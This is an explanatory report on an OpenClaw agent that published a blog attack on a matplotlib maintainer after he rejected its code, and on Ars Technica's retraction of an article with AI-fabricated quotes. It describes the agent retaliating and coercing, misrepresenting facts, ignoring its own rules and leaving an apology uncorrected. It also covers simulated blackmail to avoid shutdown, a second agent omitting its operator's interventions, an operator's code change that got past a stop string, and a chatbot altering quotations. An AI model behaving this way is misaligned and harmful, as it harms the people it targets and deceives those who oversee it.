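# Ars Technica's 2026 retraction of an AI-agent story containing AI-fabricated quotes

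## The rejected code and the agent's attack on the maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the Python plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected code the agent had submitted. Two days later Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast, ran an article about the episode that attributed fabricated quotations to Shambaugh. In an editor's note that PC Gamer quoted in *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the site admitted that an AI tool had generated them. Ars Technica retracted the whole article instead of correcting part of it.

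### Matplotlib, its rule on AI, and OpenClaw

Matplotlib is the usual tool for drawing charts in Python. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, put its downloads at about 130 million a month. The library is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes by submitting a set of edits, called a pull request, on the code-hosting site GitHub. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the edits and either merges them into the library or closes the request.

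Tim Hoffmann, another matplotlib maintainer, argued that AI agents can raise the volume of incoming code almost without limit, while a handful of core developers must still check it by hand. Malik quotes his comment in *When AI Fights Back*.

Matplotlib responded with a rule that, as Shambaugh described it, any new code needs a human in the loop who can demonstrate an understanding of the change. In the 2025 edition of its *Contributing guide*, Matplotlib asked people who used AI to make sure that they fully understood their changes and could explain them. By 23 February 2026, when Golin (2026) copied the policy for another open-source project, NuttX, to vote on adopting, it also banned posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. It is unclear which wording was in force on 10 February, when the agent submitted its code, but even the milder one relied on a person being able to explain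 the change.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as posting or submitting code without anyone approving each step. OpenClaw, which many people adopted in early 2026, is free software for running an agent on a user's own computer with a choice of models. Each OpenClaw agent has a "soul document", a plain-English file named SOUL.md that describes who the agent is. Both the person who sets up the agent and the agent itself can edit this file. In a follow-up post, *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh quoted from the default version, which includes instructions to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking.

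The agent went by MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. It had a website and blog, where it described itself as a specialist in scientific coding. The person who set it up and ran it has remained anonymous.

### From the pull request to the apology

The rejected code was a minor optimization. Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib often calls column_stack, a function from the numerical library NumPy, where a different combination of NumPy functions would do the same job faster. He wrote up the problem and its solution as issue 31130, an entry in matplotlib's public list of things to fix, and ran the benchmarks. The maintainers set the task aside as a "good first issue", matplotlib's label for well-documented work suited to new contributors.

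On 10 February MJ Rathbun submitted pull request 31132 in response. *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent's post of that day, describes a first attempt in which a script mechanically replaced all 52 uses of column_stack across 20 files, and the project's automated checks failed almost immediately. The two methods are not always interchangeable, because column_stack accepts a one-dimensional array alongside a two-dimensional one and treats it as an extra column, while the replacement requires arrays of compatible shape. The agent cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the checks passed.

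MJ Rathbun advertised a 36% gain, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. A commenter with the username nimble objected that 36% is the reduction in running time, which corresponds to a 57% speed-up, and that the agent had copied the figures from the original issue. If so, Shambaugh had made the measurement himself.

Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the contributor's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that, according to the discussion under the issue, "this issue is intended for human contributors" (DeepakNess, *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*). The agent replied on the same thread with a link to a blog post and the line "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). DeepakNess puts the reply about 30 minutes after the closure, while Malik puts it at 05:23 UTC on 11 February, five hours after the closure. The agent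 wrote that everything from submission to public dispute had taken two hours, which fits only the shorter interval.

The linked post, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, was about 1,100 words long by Shambaugh's count. Shambaugh reported in *The Operator Came Forward* that the agent's operator later denied ordering or reviewing the post.

MJ Rathbun published a second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), on the same day. It is written as a work log and lists the attack among the agent's completed tasks. Under the heading "Counterattack", the agent recorded that it had written and published the first post, linked to it from the closed pull request and made it "a permanent public record". One lesson it drew was "Research is weaponizable". Its plans included watching whether Shambaugh would respond or double down, possibly appealing to the other maintainers, and keeping a file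 of future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

The apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, is also dated 11 February. In it the agent acknowledged that the issue had been for new human contributors under the project's AI policy, called its response "personal and unfair", and wrote that a contributor who disagrees should ask for clarification. Shambaugh gave the same advice in his reply on the thread and added that such personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban. But the agent did not correct any particular claim about him in the apology, and it was still submitting code to other projects when he published his first account on 12 February.

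### How the attack worked

The research behind the post was simple. *Two Hours of War* preserves the agent's commands under the comment "Research the target". The agent fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile, then listed his issues and pull requests in matplotlib, and found at least seven merged requests that improved performance. Shambaugh says it also searched the wider internet for personal information and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this". The damage came from the story the agent built on this public information.

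The agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy, arguing that he had won acceptance for a 25% speed-up of his own and then refused a better one of 36%. The comparison is weak because the percentages were measured on two different operations, and ranking them requires knowing how often each operation runs and how long it takes. More importantly, it omits that Shambaugh had found the 36% improvement himself and could have made the change, which he wrote would have taken him less time than describing and benchmarking the task. He left it for a newcomer instead, following the same restriction that the agent called discrimination.

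Shambaugh also wrote that the post presented hallucinated details as truth, although he did not list them. In one misleading passage, MJ Rathbun denied that Shambaugh had closed the request because the code "broke anything". The final version did not break anything, but the post left out that the first version had failed the project's checks, which the agent had described on its own blog a day earlier.

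The agent had no evidence of Shambaugh's motives, only a two-sentence closing comment, but it claimed that he had felt threatened and was protecting a "little fiefdom" out of insecurity. The post even put his supposed thoughts in quotation marks, having him ask himself what he is worth if a machine can optimize code, though Shambaugh had not written or said anything like that.

The agent recast a project rule as prejudice in two steps. Shambaugh's comment had tied the closure to the purpose of one issue and pointed to the discussion where the maintainers explained it. The agent left out that purpose, so the contributor's identity became the only reason given. It then attributed the project's decision to Shambaugh personally, writing that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". These changes made it natural to describe the closure as discrimination, and a reader who has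 not opened the thread cannot tell what is missing.

Shambaugh called the result an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". A gatekeeper here is someone who controls what goes into software that many other programs depend on, and the agent tried to shame him publicly into accepting its code. He also likened the episode to blackmail, which overstates what happened, since the agent did not threaten to reveal anything. Shambaugh himself judged the attack "ineffectual", but he worried about people who had something to hide or were less prepared. Willison, a programmer who writes regularly about AI, compared the episode to one in December 2025, when agents from a project named AI Village bothered prominent open-source developers with unsolicited "acts of kindness". He thought the matplotlib case was significantly worse because the agent was trying to coerce someone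 into approving code.

### Should the maintainers have merged the code?

Apart from the insults, the agent made an argument that many programmers agree with. Users benefit from faster code whoever wrote it, the revised change passed the automated checks, and Shambaugh closed it without a technical review. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of the publishing software WordPress, wrote in *Misaligned PRs* (2026) that he would probably have accepted the pull request. He also noted that if nobody can hold copyright in AI-created work, it is unclear whether a contributor can license such work to a project in the usual way.

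Shambaugh's main reply is that the issue existed to let a beginner go through the whole process on something small but real, with maintainers at hand to help, and perhaps stay on as a contributor. He could have written the code himself in less time. An agent that completes the task uses up the opportunity, and the teaching effort is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". This seems right for issues of this type, which the 2025 guide already described as suited to newcomers. It does not settle what a project should do with a sound AI contribution to an ordinary issue. There, the reasons to refuse are the time review takes and the need for someone who can answer for the code, and a project with more reviewers might reasonably choose differently.

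He also wrote that, in further discussion, the maintainers decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth the effort, so they would not have merged it anyway. Malik reports that Hoffmann's benchmarks showed a clear advantage only for arrays of more than about 3,000 elements, and that another contributor, Antony Lee, found that the crossover point varied between machines. The 36% improvement was real under one set of conditions but was a poor guide to what users would notice.

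A commenter named John, writing under Shambaugh's follow-up post, saw a contradiction between the two replies. He argued that if the maintainers would never have merged the change, a human beginner would have wasted the same effort and been just as annoyed. He said Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the request on performance grounds without mentioning the submitter's identity. Another commenter, Iori, answered that a request can fail for two reasons at once, and that a human would at least have received feedback to learn from.

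Accounts differ on when the maintainers reached their verdict on performance. Shambaugh's wording places it after he closed the request, in which case he could not have cited it at the time. Malik writes that they had dropped the issue before the agent submitted anything. Shambaugh's order is more likely, because he closed the request on the ground that the issue was meant for human contributors, which would have been an odd reason to give if the project had already abandoned the task. John is still right that the task turned out to be a poor one to offer a beginner, but that is a criticism of how the maintainers chose the issue and does not strengthen the agent's claim to it.

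Matplotlib's maintainers have since clarified their policy. The June 2026 edition of the project's *Contributing guide* states that they will close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues, and it lists having bots or agents interact directly with the project as an unacceptable use of AI.

### The public reaction

The attack did not get the code merged, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. He noticed that this generally happened where people had linked directly to MJ Rathbun's blog, and less where readers had started from his own account or the full GitHub thread. He wrote that the post was well made and emotionally compelling, and that checking every claim one reads is an impossible amount of work, so he did not think these readers were foolish.

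The figure of a quarter is Shambaugh's impression rather than a survey result. He did not describe a sample, a count, or how he decided which side a comment was on. As the target of the post, he saw only the comments that reached him, and people who comment on such a quarrel differ from the larger number who only read about it. Some of the comments may have come from agents; at least one commenter on his follow-up post identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. Reactions in the GitHub thread leaned toward Shambaugh, whose closing comment drew more than 100 approving reactions, according to Malik, but those came from people who were already looking at the project's side of the story.

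His observation about links is more informative than the number, but it has the same weakness, because people who arrive through different links may already have held different opinions. It does fit the way the post was written. The reason for the closure was one click away, in the discussion of issue 31130, and the agent's version convinced mainly people who had not read that discussion.

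## How far the agent acted on its own

In his first post, on 12 February, Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely" no human had told the agent to attack him. At the time, he had little evidence beyond the agent's public activity and the reputation of OpenClaw agents, which people often start and then leave alone for days. About six days after the attack, the operator anonymously published an account and the agent's soul document, which are the main evidence along with the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh never obtained the messages between the operator and the agent, which could settle the question.

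### The operator's account

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from their own files, and gave the agent its own accounts, so their personal data could not leak. They also switched between models from different providers so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Its job, in words Shambaugh quotes, was to be "an autonomous scientific coder" that found bugs, fixed them and opened pull requests.

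A language model acts only when prompted, so the operator had the agent set up and manage its own scheduled tasks. These prompted it at set times to check GitHub for mentions of its name, look for projects, submit changes and answer comments. The operator also told it to blog frequently about its work, because reading a blog was easier than getting messages. When Shambaugh closed its request, the agent, which was meant for fixing code, therefore already had a blog and a standing instruction to write about its experiences.

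The operator described their own part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". Typical messages were "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was bringing such decisions to the operator, who handed them back, so much of its independence was the operator's choice.

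The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile or reading the post before it went up. As Shambaugh reproduces them, these two denials are separated by the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is almost certainly missing a "not". The operator says they answered only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported negative feedback. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology, which Shambaugh called half-hearted: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize".

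A GitHub comment by the agent gives this account some support. The agent wrote that after the matplotlib incident, its operator told it to work things out with maintainers and not "waste tokens arguing" (tokens are units of text that a model processes). But it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself the guidance. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

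The agent kept submitting code and blogging for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why it was left running. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. By the time he published his fourth post, crabby-rathbun was no longer active on GitHub. The operator knew about the complaints before shutting the agent down, since by the operator's own account the agent had reported them, but the delay does not prove that the operator ordered the attack.

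### The soul document

OpenClaw's default soul document, which Shambaugh quoted before the operator came forward, includes "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." In MJ Rathbun's version, this had become "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The default advice to have opinions had become "Have strong opinions", and the principle "be genuinely helpful" was gone.

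The line that best fits the attack is "Don't stand down", followed by an instruction not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". This gives an agent that treats a closed pull request as discrimination a reason to fight back. Other instructions were to be resourceful, to "call things out" and to champion free speech. Shambaugh thought it was easy to see how such instructions could lead to the attack, but he was most struck by how ordinary the file was. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The blogger Theahura, whom he quotes, was suspicious of the lines about being a god and about free speech, but still called the file "a very tame configuration".

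The file also prohibited what the agent did. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule" it reads "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The file also contains the instruction "charm over cruelty". The agent followed neither, and it wrote 1,100 words despite the line "Brevity is mandatory". A soul document influences a model along with the rest of its context, but the model does not have to follow it as a computer follows a program. It is therefore hard to say that the file caused the attack, because anyone who knows the outcome can pick out the lines that fit and ignore the rest. A fair test would run the same model in the same situation many times, with and without the suspect lines. Shambaugh does not report such a test or say which of the operator's models wrote the post.

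Nenad N, a commenter under Shambaugh's fourth post, blamed the design instead of the wording. He argued that this one file was the agent's only safety layer. That goes a little too far, since commercial models usually have their own safety training, but the operator's set-up did lack the obvious safeguard of requiring a person to approve each post before it went up.

It is unclear who wrote the file. Shambaugh thought that "Your a scientific programming God!" and the reference to the "1st ammendment" sounded distinctly human, and language models seldom make such spelling mistakes. Many other lines looked to him like AI writing, and the file ends with an invitation for the agent to update it. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, but said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had absorbed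 material there.

That explanation is not very convincing for these two lines. The free-speech line contains the misspelling "ammendment". In the copy that Shambaugh published, the opening words of the "Don't stand down" line have curly apostrophes, while the rest of the file has straight ones. He took curly apostrophes in the operator's own post as a sign that a person had written it in a word processor, and by the same test a person probably pasted in this line. This is weak evidence, and the agent could have copied the words from somewhere else. But the file also included an instruction to tell the user about any changes, so if the agent added the lines, either it broke that rule or the operator missed the notice.

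### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked his readers to help analyze the agent's behavior. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh used the method to collect a fuller set of data, which he published. MJ Rathbun had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this stretch. Shambaugh also looked for a pattern by time of day, but he thought the result mostly reflected when American users were awake, because the agent was often responding to other people.

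The account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, which is strong evidence that software was running it. The pattern also fits the scheduled tasks that the operator later described. Shambaugh called it good evidence that the agent "was acting autonomously at the time", but that depends on what autonomy means. The operator could have told the agent to retaliate in a private message that took a few seconds to type and left no trace in GitHub's data, and the activity would have looked the same as if the agent had chosen to retaliate. Shambaugh acknowledged in the same post that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

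### Three explanations and their odds

In his fourth post, Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations, putting 75% on the agent having researched, written and published the attack without instruction or approval. The blog and the GitHub activity existed before the dispute, and the agent's long posts followed each other too quickly to have been written by hand. Their style was also very different from that of the operator's own post, which wandered and had spelling mistakes. The agent later apologized and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh thought was unlike a troll. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggested that no operator was present.

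This 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative soul document and neglected the consequences, and the possibility that the agent became combative by repeatedly editing its own file. Shambaugh did not give separate odds for each. His best guess was a mix of the two, with the operator supplying several lines, the agent adding others, and the operator keeping "a loose eye on it". He thought the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it when the story spread.

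Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, could have made up their account and the soul document, and was able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours. They might have wanted attention or enjoyed the trouble. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story going viral on the forum Hacker News. That would suggest a motive if the operator created it, but Shambaugh thought opportunistic outsiders were more likely.

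The remaining 5% covered the possibility that a person was posing as an AI, either writing the post themselves or producing it in an ordinary chat session. No attack of this kind had happened before. Shambaugh cited an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He noted that it was unclear whether they wrote the posts themselves or prompted agents to do so.

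Most of the evidence for the 75% figure suggests only that a human didn't write the post while posing as the agent. If the operator had typed one sentence telling the agent to hit back, the post would have appeared just as quickly and in the same machine-like prose. The evidence that the operator gave no such instruction is weaker, and consists mainly of the operator's denial, the agent's muddled comment and assumptions about how a troll behaves. The apology is also ambiguous, because the operator admits telling the agent to be more professional, which may have prompted it. Évelyne, another commenter, thought the attack differed too much in tone from the rest of the agent's blog. She suspected that the operator had been playing a character through the agent and took the rejection personally.

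The odds are the personal judgment of Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack. He did not calculate them from how often agents do such things, which nobody knew. He had leaned toward autonomy from the first day, and his warnings about AI agents are more striking if no human ordered the attack, but he also set out the evidence against his view in detail. An undirected attack seems the most likely explanation, but the 75% figure is a much rougher estimate than it appears.

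Others were more doubtful. 404 Media emailed Shambaugh and an address that seemed to belong to the agent, and heard back from neither. Its article, *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, concluded that there was "no way of knowing" whether MJ Rathbun was acting autonomously or was a human pretending to be an AI, and pointed out that humans had been behind much of the supposedly remarkable AI behavior on Moltbook. The blog Pixel Envy, in *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, called it irresponsible to take such an extraordinary story at face value and thought a mix of generated text and human intervention was likely. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that an AI can no more take responsibility than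 a typewriter can.

404 Media's article appeared before the operator came forward. The operator's account makes a human impostor less likely, but it does not resolve Feenberg's objection. The soul document was only part of the model's input when it wrote the attack, and the operator's messages are the part that matters most here.

### Does it matter who decided?

Shambaugh replied to doubters that the attack was bad news whether or not a person ordered it. If a person did, then one person with a hundred agents can harass thousands of people, and the victims cannot trace who is responsible. If the agent acted alone, then software attacked a human who was in its way. In his second post he called this "a distinction with little difference", and in his fourth he wrote that the exact degree of autonomy was interesting for safety researchers but changed nothing for everyone else.

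The next target of such a post has largely the same problem whether a person or an agent thought of it, and the post takes almost no effort to produce either way. But a commenter called ag objected that it is "very important" who did it, because vagueness lets people pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent malfunction. An operator who ordered the attack meant to hurt someone, while one who told an agent to stop asking and then did not check what it was doing was careless, which is a different and usually lesser fault.

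Whether someone directed the attack also affects what can be learned from the episode about AI models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguish two kinds of failure. In harmful compliance, a model carries out a harmful request, while in agentic misalignment, it pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions. A directed attack would be harmful compliance, and the remedy would be models that refuse such requests. Shambaugh argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse when used through their own websites, but ag replied that nobody would ask for a "hit piece" in those words, and that they would instead ask for an emotional response to discrimination, which a model might well write.

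An undirected attack would be more surprising, because the model would have come up with the harmful method itself. Even then, it would not fit the definition of agentic misalignment neatly. The soul document contained both "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole", so the agent arguably followed one instruction at the expense of the other. Lynch and colleagues do not address this problem when they describe the incident as a "real-world warning sign" in which an autonomous agent tried to coerce a maintainer. They also treat the agent's autonomy as settled, though Shambaugh himself put its likelihood at 75%. Even if they are right, a single case shows that such behavior is possible, but not how common it is among the many OpenClaw agents in use.

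### The comparison with simulated blackmail

In his first post, Shambaugh linked his experience to tests Anthropic published in 2025. In these simulations, AI models acting as agents sometimes tried to avoid being shut down through harmful acts, such as threatening to reveal an extramarital affair. Shambaugh noted that Anthropic had called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, but wrote that the threat was no longer theoretical.

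In both cases, an agent met an obstacle and put pressure on the person responsible for it. But MJ Rathbun denounced Shambaugh in public straight away and made no private threat. The stakes were also much lower for MJ Rathbun, which faced a closed pull request rather than its own shutdown.

In one respect, though, the matplotlib case is more troubling than the tests. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's researchers as saying that they had deliberately forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. MJ Rathbun could have asked why the issue was closed to it, or moved on to another project, as it later did. If nobody told it to attack, it chose a harmful option when harmless ones were easily available.

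Anthropic's later explanation of the blackmail results may also be relevant. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the main cause was safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not teach models how to behave when using tools. As a result, they argue, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model playing MJ Rathbun, a "scientific programming God" that has just been turned away for being an AI, is in a similar position, but this is only a plausible parallel because the model behind the attack is unknown.

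Kutasov and colleagues also report large improvements since then. Training on scenarios similar to the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations unlike those it was trained on. These improvements help only if an agent's operator picks a model that has them.

### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

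A month after the matplotlib dispute, another OpenClaw agent blogged about people who had turned it away. TomWikiAssist, which ran on Claude, wrote and edited Wikipedia articles in early March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and the agent then admitted it was an AI agent. An editor blocked the account. The agent then complained about the editors' conduct on the account's discussion page, and an administrator removed its access to that page too.

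On 12 March the agent moved to its own blog. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block "fair" because it had not applied for approval to run as a bot, but objected to the questions that followed about who was behind it. It named individual editors and accused one of trying to manipulate it, but it did not invent motives for them as MJ Rathbun had for Shambaugh. When an editor asked whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, it answered that he had set "a general direction", that it had picked the articles itself, and that he had not reviewed the edits.

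Some Wikipedia editors doubted that it was a real bot. One replied that this made no practical difference, because they would have to treat a human pretending to be an AI agent the same way. Shambaugh made the same argument, which works well for someone who only has to decide whether to block an account.

In this case, however, the operator was identified, and he told a reporter that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). He had probably intervened elsewhere too. Editors had twice posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding, and The Wikipedian reports that it stopped the agent the first time but not the second. An editor who searched the agent's public code found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. In its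 post, the agent mentioned neither the suggestion nor the code change, and wrote only that the string had no effect on its responses.

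## How invented quotes got into the article

Ars Technica published its article about MJ Rathbun at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 February 2026, the day after Shambaugh's first blog post. The time comes from the site's retraction notice, reproduced in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, wrote the article. Shambaugh wrote that Ars Technica was not among the outlets that contacted him. The article attributed the disputed quotations to his blog and linked to it, so anyone could have checked them.

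### The reporter's account

Edwards posted an explanation on the social network Bluesky on Sunday 15 February. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces it in full. He had been ill with COVID all week and had missed work on Monday and Tuesday. On Friday he was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep, adding material from Shambaugh's new post to a draft from Thursday.

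Edwards tried an "experimental Claude Code-based AI tool". Claude Code is Anthropic's software that lets its Claude models carry out programming and other tasks on a user's computer, and people can build their own tools on it. Edwards wanted this one to extract "relevant verbatim source material" from Shambaugh's post and list it as references for his outline. The tool refused to process the post. Edwards attributed this to content policy restrictions, because Shambaugh was describing harassment.

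Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He wrote that during this exchange he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words. The paraphrases went into his outline notes as quotations, and he moved them into the draft without checking them against the blog. He took full responsibility, apologized to Shambaugh, and said that Orland had "no role in this error" and had trusted him to provide accurate quotes. He also said that he and Orland had written the article's text themselves.

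Edwards does not say what he asked ChatGPT once it had the text, or whether its answer put the sentences in quotation marks. If he asked for quotations and got invented ones, the model failed at the task and he didn't notice. If he asked only about the refusal and later took sentences from a summary, the model may not have made an error, and the mistake was in his note-taking. Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, referred to quotations "generated by an AI tool", which fits the first version slightly better. Neither man's statement includes the chat.

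### Shambaugh's guess about the scraper block

Before Edwards spoke, Shambaugh had suggested a different explanation. His blog blocks AI agents from automatically fetching the text of its pages. He guessed that the authors had asked ChatGPT or a similar chatbot to collect quotations or write the whole article, and that it made up plausible quotations when it could not open the page.

In both Shambaugh's and Edwards's accounts, a chatbot produced the quotes and nobody checked them. But in Shambaugh's account the chatbot didn't have the text of his post, while Edwards says he pasted it in. Shambaugh also thought AI might have written the whole article, but Edwards denies that it did.

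Edwards's account is the only first-hand one. Shambaugh knew what he had written and how his site was set up, but he presented the rest as a guess. Edwards had a motive to make the mistake look small, though he admitted that he turned to a second AI tool after the first failed and that he skipped a basic check.

A comment Shambaugh left under the article gives some support to Edwards's account. According to a copy that a user called usefulposter posted on Hacker News, Shambaugh objected to the quotations "in the second half of the article". Errors would probably cluster there if Edwards had a sound draft on Thursday and added the blog material on Friday, whereas a chatbot that wrote the whole article without access to the post could have invented quotations anywhere in it.

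Techdirt later merged the two accounts, reporting that Claude had returned an error because Shambaugh's blog blocks AI crawlers, which Edwards did not say. A refusal on safety grounds is plausible, because Shambaugh wrote in a post that chatbots' safety filters often ended the conversation when he asked them to research the episode. Kim Bruning, a commenter on that post, suggested another cause: on pages connected with the dispute, people had been posting a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding. Wikipedia editors also used this string against TomWikiAssist.

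Edwards turned to ChatGPT because he did not understand the refusal, so he may have arrived at the harassment explanation afterwards. The cause of the refusal does little to explain the invented quotes, since by his account ChatGPT had the full text.

### Why a model may paraphrase instead of copying

Copying and pasting a sentence keeps its characters unchanged, but a language model generates its answer one token at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far, then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. If that text includes a blog post, the post's exact wording becomes more probable, and models can often reproduce long passages correctly. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the next word will match the post. If the model selects a more common phrase instead, it continues from its own wording, which makes further departures more likely.

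Small chances of error add up over a whole quotation. For illustration, a model with a 99% chance of reproducing each word correctly, independently of the others, would get a 31-word quotation completely right only about 73% of the time. A model that is copying pasted text should do much better than 99% per word, while one that is summarizing will change most of the wording. Models generate quotation marks the same way they generate any other characters, so the marks do not show that the words inside them have been matched to a source.

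Inventing a quotation without having the text is a somewhat different problem. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, quotes researchers at OpenAI who argue that training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". This would explain the failure Shambaugh imagined, in which a chatbot could not open a page and invented quotes instead. It is less relevant to Edwards's account, in which the correct words were available to the model.

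### How often chatbots get quotations wrong

For the same report, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and their journalists graded 2,709 of them. Of these, 1,053 included a direct quotation, and 12% of those had significant problems with the accuracy of their quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies roughly 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined.

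In an earlier BBC study of chatbot answers from December 2024, 13% of the quotations taken from BBC articles were either altered or absent from the article, according to Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*. The later figure is similar, but it is a share of answers containing quotations rather than a share of quotations, so we can't tell from the two whether chatbots improved.

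One of the EBU examples closely resembles what Edwards described. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", which is similar in meaning but blunter. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) classes Perplexity's version as an altered quote, because it partly matches something she said, and reserves "fabricated" for completely invented quotes.

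Neither study measured the risk Edwards took. The assistants in the 2025 tests answered questions about the news and cited sources, whereas Edwards supplied a single text, which should make exact copying easier. The models have also changed since then. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, but the study's figures describe the free chatbots of mid-2025. Those figures show that wrong quotations were common enough then for a reporter covering AI to expect them.

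### Checking one quotation

In one of the false quotations, Shambaugh supposedly wrote that AI agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale", and that even inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". Neither "personalized narratives" nor "persistent public record" appears in his post of 12 February. Both appear in his next post, because there he reproduced the false quotation and reused its last phrase to remark that the misquotation was now part of the public record too.

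Most of the false quotation has a rough counterpart in what Shambaugh did write:

| False quotation | Text on Shambaugh's page |
|---|---|
| "research individuals" | "researched my code contributions" |
| "generate personalized narratives" | "constructed a 'hypocrisy' narrative" |
| "publish them online at scale" | "posted this screed publicly on the open internet" |
| "inaccurate or exaggerated" | "presented hallucinated details as truth" |
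| "persistent public record" | "Blog posts create permanent documentation of bad behavior" |

This fits Edwards's description of a paraphrase, but it changed Shambaugh's meaning. He was describing what one agent had done to him, while the false quotation printed by Ars Technica is a general statement about what agents can do. It also leaves out his anger and his statement that "the appropriate emotional response is terror".

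The line about permanent documentation in the last row of the table is MJ Rathbun's, from a list of lessons that Shambaugh had reproduced on his page. ChatGPT may have mixed up the two speakers, in which case Ars Technica attributed a version of the agent's idea to Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked. But Shambaugh also worried that a future employer's chatbot might find the attack, and the invented phrase could be a summary of that.

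404 Media checked another quotation and did not find it in the blog either. In this quotation, Shambaugh supposedly predicted that "the boundary between human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace, and that volunteer communities "will need tools and norms" to deal with this. It is harder to see this as a paraphrase because, although Shambaugh did discuss who is responsible for agents, the call for tools and norms reads more like a generic conclusion that a chatbot might add to a summary.

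Shambaugh's statement that he never wrote the words, together with Edwards's admission, rules out the possibility that the quotations came from an earlier version of his blog post. A failed search alone does not always prove a quotation false, because authors can edit web pages after a reporter has read them. S. Ben Melhuish, a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, considered this possibility and also rejected it.

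Software could do the same check automatically by searching the source for each passage in quotation marks, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. This would have caught both of these quotations, but it would miss genuine words attributed to the wrong person. MJ Rathbun's line about permanent documentation, for example, would pass if attributed to Shambaugh, because it appears on his page. Someone therefore still has to read each quotation in context.

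### The checks that nobody made

As Aftermath pointed out, Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages long and in plain English, so checking a few quotations against it would have taken minutes. There were several opportunities to do so:

- When the Claude-based tool refused the post, Edwards could have copied the passages he wanted from the page himself.
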